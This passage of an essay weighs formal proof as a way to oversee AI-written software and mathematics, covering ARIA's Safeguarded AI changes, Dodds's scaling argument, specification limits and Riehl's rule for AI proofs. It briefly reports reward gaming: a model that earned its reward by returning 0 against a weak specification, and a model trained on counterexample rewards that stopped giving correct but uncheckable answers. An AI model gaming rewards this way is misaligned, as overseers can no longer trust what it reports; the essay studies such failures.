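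In November 2025 Dalrymple, then its director, cancelled an £18 million effort to train specialized models. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were expected to gain many of the needed abilities anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The agency later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems, though projects from the first phase continue. One of these project teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

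Ammann, who now directs the program, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program will build open-source tools for AI-written proofs until it ends in late 2027, and will apply them mainly to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Under a funding call that closed in July 2026, some teams could apply to build verified components and others to attack them.

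Security is a sensible place to start. Ammann cites an earlier American program in which verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The agency changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the lack of agreement, so its decision is weak evidence against gatekeepers as an engineering approach. It is stronger evidence against a worldwide requirement. The decision also removed what would have been one of the most direct tests of guaranteed safe AI outside software.

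### Why proof might keep up with AI

Mike Dodds, a scientist at the research company Galois, makes an argument that doesn't depend on worldwide agreement. He gave it in a lecture in April 2026, *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?* (Dodds, 2026), and an unsigned summary, *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), sets out the details. It has four premises:

1. AI systems will produce work that is too large for people to review, such as a change of 600,000 lines to a program.
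2. As they get better at producing such work, they also get better at proving it correct.
3. A reliable checker can test the proofs.
4. People can state what they want, and can recognize a statement that is wrong.

If all four are true, oversight by proof improves along with AI, while human review falls behind.

Few people dispute the first premise, and strong evidence for the second emerged in 2026. Anthropic's system took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September and 30 hours in November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize OpenAI's 166-page proof, which the company formalized in 17 hours. Cook multiplies 166 pages by 40 hours per page, an old rule of thumb for textbooks, and then by 20 because research papers are denser.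 The time saved is enormous, even though the factor of 20 is a guess and the 17 hours are elapsed time rather than the total work of all the machines.

The third premise holds well enough if users run several independent kernels, but the fourth is much weaker. According to the summary of Dodds's lecture, seL4 has about 9,000 lines of C and a 5,000-line specification, so a reviewer who reads only the specification saves less than half the reading. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) is more optimistic, because a person only has to check the short statement of a theorem and can leave hundreds of pages of argument to the machine. This works for Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one line, but less well for an operating system, whose specification is much longer.

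Having AI write proofs may even make specifications worse. People who write their own proofs often discover a bad specification along the way. One that is suspiciously easy to prove is probably too weak, and one that is impossible to prove probably doesn't match the code. A member of Dodds's audience pointed out that people lose these warnings when AI does the proving. Developers could recover some of them by asking the AI to report which specifications had proofs of only a few lines, but only if they read the reports.

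Dalrymple also argues for using proofs in training. He says a checker's feedback is harder to exploit than a set of tests because the program has to be correct in every case. Proofs do have this advantage over tests, but Tan's model still earned its reward by returning 0 when the specification required only a nonnegative number.

Supporters admit that a proof can't protect against every danger. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, an agenda for this kind of work, warns that code could meet every stated condition and still contain text that manipulates the person who reads it. But checking proofs has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how the model works or whether it has good intentions.

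### Can anyone specify the world?

Dodds himself gives the most detailed account of how hard specification is. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, he argues that a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, would be absurdly expensive but possible, while nobody knows what it would mean to verify a web browser, because no one has a precise description of what a browser should do.

Although PDF has a published standard, every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files, because users blame the reader when a file won't open, and each does so differently. Galois worked for several years on a formal specification, but it didn't match what real readers do or define what they should do. For most of the files in one large collection, the team couldn't say whether they were good or bad. Making proofs easier to produce would not have helped, because the people who use PDFs have never agreed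 on which files are good.

Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology "do not have anything like complete symbolic rule sets". Omohundro replies that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, that each branch of engineering has its own formal models, and that people can design new systems whose safety is provable. Another commenter answers that someone who knew only the basic theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict how it freezes under pressure. Engineers use approximations that they have tested in particular conditions.

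Omohundro may be right about the basic laws, but a gatekeeper needs a model small enough to reason about, and any model that small leaves things out. His point about design is stronger, because an engineer can give a machine a simple fail-safe mode and prove something about that mode, while nobody can redesign a human body or an economy to make proofs easier.

Specifying that a program harms nothing else is harder. One commenter imagines a program that sends ordinary requests to somebody's database server and triggers an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every system the program might touch. A specification could forbid all outside contact, but that would make the program useless for most purposes. The commenter thinks the problem is much worse for synthetic DNA.

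I find no good answer to this in the replies. Omohundro's own aim is narrower: he wants to protect particular infrastructure, with software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secret keys. The owner of a server can specify what must never happen to it, whatever anyone sends it. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* describes the benefit as confining failures to places where the specification doesn't match the world. Attackers then have fewer places to look, as with lean-zip, where both bugs were outside the proofs. That is a good reason to verify a firewall, but it doesn't support the claim that a proof can make a general-purpose AI system safe.

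### A rule for AI-written mathematics

Mathematics avoids most of these problems because its objects have exact definitions. In *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, Riehl proposed in 2025 that mathematicians should not count an AI-generated text as a proof unless it pairs a readable text with a formalization of every definition, theorem and proof. The proposal also requires a proof assistant to accept the formalization and expert referees to vet both parts.

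Riehl, who edits a journal in a field where papers are long and technical, worries about AI proofs that look right but contain one small error. In one of her examples, a student asked Gemini whether the orthogonal matrices, those whose transpose is their inverse, form a subspace. Gemini defined the terms correctly but answered yes, partly because it treated the zero matrix as orthogonal, even though the zero matrix has no inverse. Current models rarely make such crude mistakes, but AI has still produced bad papers. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?* (2026) that about 12 preprints posted in September 2025 mentioned the Hodge conjecture, and about 11 of them were AI-generated nonsense.

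The rule is deliberately stricter for AI than for people. Riehl argues that mathematicians don't post a proof unless they believe it, and that a model's proof comes with no such assurance. She also says that a theorem is often still true when a human's proof of it contains a mistake. The formalization of the classification of finite simple groups gives some support for this. Quanta Magazine reports that the company Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. But these papers belong to one of the most closely studied theorems in mathematics, so they probably contain fewer serious errors than most.

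Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, responded in *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), an online thread among users of Lean. He said that people searching for a proof also learn from failed attempts and comparisons with earlier work, and that some of this insight reaches the reader through the way they write. A machine's proof may pass every test but lack this insight. Tao saw Riehl's rule as a way to ensure that the literature still gets both correctness and insight. He also suggested a milder version, in which authors formalize only the most intricate part of an argument and justify the rest in the usual way. Riehl agreed that this makes sense in many cases.

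Timothy Chow raised two practical objections in the same thread. He argued that human proofs can't be cleanly separated from AI proofs. He had served on a committee that gave a prize to a proof that relied on a commercial algebra program, and he asked whether Riehl's rule would have disqualified it. He also expected many authors to lie about AI help if admitting it meant months of work with a proof assistant and denying it took no effort. Another participant had already met a doctoral student who hid a model's help with a key idea for fear of being looked down on.

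The second objection has weakened since 2025, because AI can now do much of the formalizing in hours. The first has become stronger, because more mathematicians use AI for part of their work. A rule for all new proofs would remove the need to decide which ones count as AI output, but it would affect people who never use AI.

Riehl's requirement for human referees is easy to overlook but important, because code can compile without proving what its author intended. Eric Vergo, a former engineer who calls himself "barely a mathematician", spent about 100 hours having Claude write more than 3,000 lines of Lean about a known fact. Everything compiled, but Vergo still couldn't tell whether the code proved what he had meant it to. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, proposed that such projects put the main statement in one short file that uses only definitions from Mathlib. A program can enforce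 that layout, so a referee knows exactly what to read. The layout doesn't help with subjects whose definitions are not yet in Mathlib, such as the Hodge conjecture.

### Correct results that nobody can use

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (October 2026), several experts in formal proof, including Avigad and Buzzard, warn against rushing to formalize everything. They want nearly all of mathematics to have a formal version eventually, but they argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted is valuable only if people use it.

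Avigad and colleagues' main example is a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres. The company Math, Inc. produced a complete AI-written version in February. The original team found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than starting again, so it discarded the code and wrote its own, still with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value either.

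They judge the Navier–Stokes proof differently because its result was new and its written argument was mostly incomprehensible, so Lean's check was what persuaded people. This distinction answers much of their worry about a requirement, because Riehl's rule concerns new claims by AI, and even ugly code settles whether such a claim is true. A rule that paid people to formalize old textbooks as fast as possible would be a worse idea, and Avigad and colleagues think a bad formalization is worse than none.

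Twenty-five Fields medalists made a broader complaint in September 2026. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. They also said that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. A Lean requirement would not resolve their complaint, because a checker tests whether a proof is correct, not whether it helps anyone understand the mathematics. Litt is more hopeful, and expects an AI that can prove a great theorem to be able to explain it too.

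John Baez, a mathematical physicist, fears that a requirement would make matters worse. In *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math* (Blanchard, 2025), another online discussion, he predicts that if universities and journals start to value formal proofs highly, people will generate large numbers of rigorous proofs of boring results. Kevin Carlson adds that verifying that a result matters is much harder than verifying that it is correct. Both are right that a formal proof is a poor measure of a result's merit. But Riehl proposes formal proof as a condition for calling something a proof, and referees could still reject a dull one.

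### What a checkable form leaves out

The same worry applies outside mathematics. If the payment record for an invoice has no field for the agent's doubts about a new supplier, the accountant never sees them. A field with a fixed list of concerns helps only with the concerns that somebody thought of in advance.

Dodds makes a related point about software. People find informal specifications useful even when they are partial, ambiguous or wrong, because they leave out whatever doesn't matter to the reader. Writing a formal specification requires deciding what should happen in each case it covers, including cases the client has never considered.

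The best evidence that checkable answers can displace others comes from Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment with buggy programs. When the reward for counterexamples was high enough, their model failed to give the uncheckable answer, "correct", for more than half of the correct programs. The experiment used one small model that could give only one of two answers, and a reward in training is different from a rule about output. Still, it shows that a model can fail to give correct but uncheckable answers without anyone intending it.

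A requirement need not have this effect. Riehl asks for a readable text as well as the formal proof, and a payment system could let the agent add a note that no program checks. Keeping the note useful is difficult. If the company rewards only records that pass the check, developers have little reason to improve the notes, and people who come to trust the check may stop reading the notes.

Vergo suggested that users could also keep what a final proof omits by saving the AI system's failed attempts and changes of strategy, which are already text. Tao reported that when he used Google's AlphaEvolve, the records of intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than the results. Chow objected that a record of every misstep would overwhelm the reader. A log is therefore most useful to readers who already have a specific question.

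### Who would pay

Verification used to depend on experts, and Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write the proofs. He also suggests that companies rarely tried because users bear much of the cost of software bugs. This is one of the better economic arguments for a legal requirement, since a developer who skips the proof saves money and passes the risk to somebody else.

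AI has cut the cost of proofs much more than the cost of specifications, which matters most to small developers. Suppose a specification takes an expert a month and costs 10,000 euros. That is 10 cents per customer for a company with 100,000 customers, but 100 euros per customer for a company with 100. Shared specifications would narrow the gap for common components such as encryption or file formats. The UK program's tools, which are open-source or freely licensed by default, should help too. But a small company would still have to specify what its own product is supposed to do.

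In mathematics, a requirement would favor people with access to strong models. Baez, who is retired, says he would never spend time on formalization, and jokes that young mathematicians who feel the same may have to work as baristas. Riehl's rule would also give referees more work, because it adds a formal statement to every AI-written paper they read. Vergo asked whether the Lean community could handle even ten projects like his a day.

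Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but one person can now produce a lot of software or mathematics with AI, so the exemption might cover much of the output that prompted the rule. Exempting people who have no lawyer would create the same problem for the proposed hyperlink rule in American courts.
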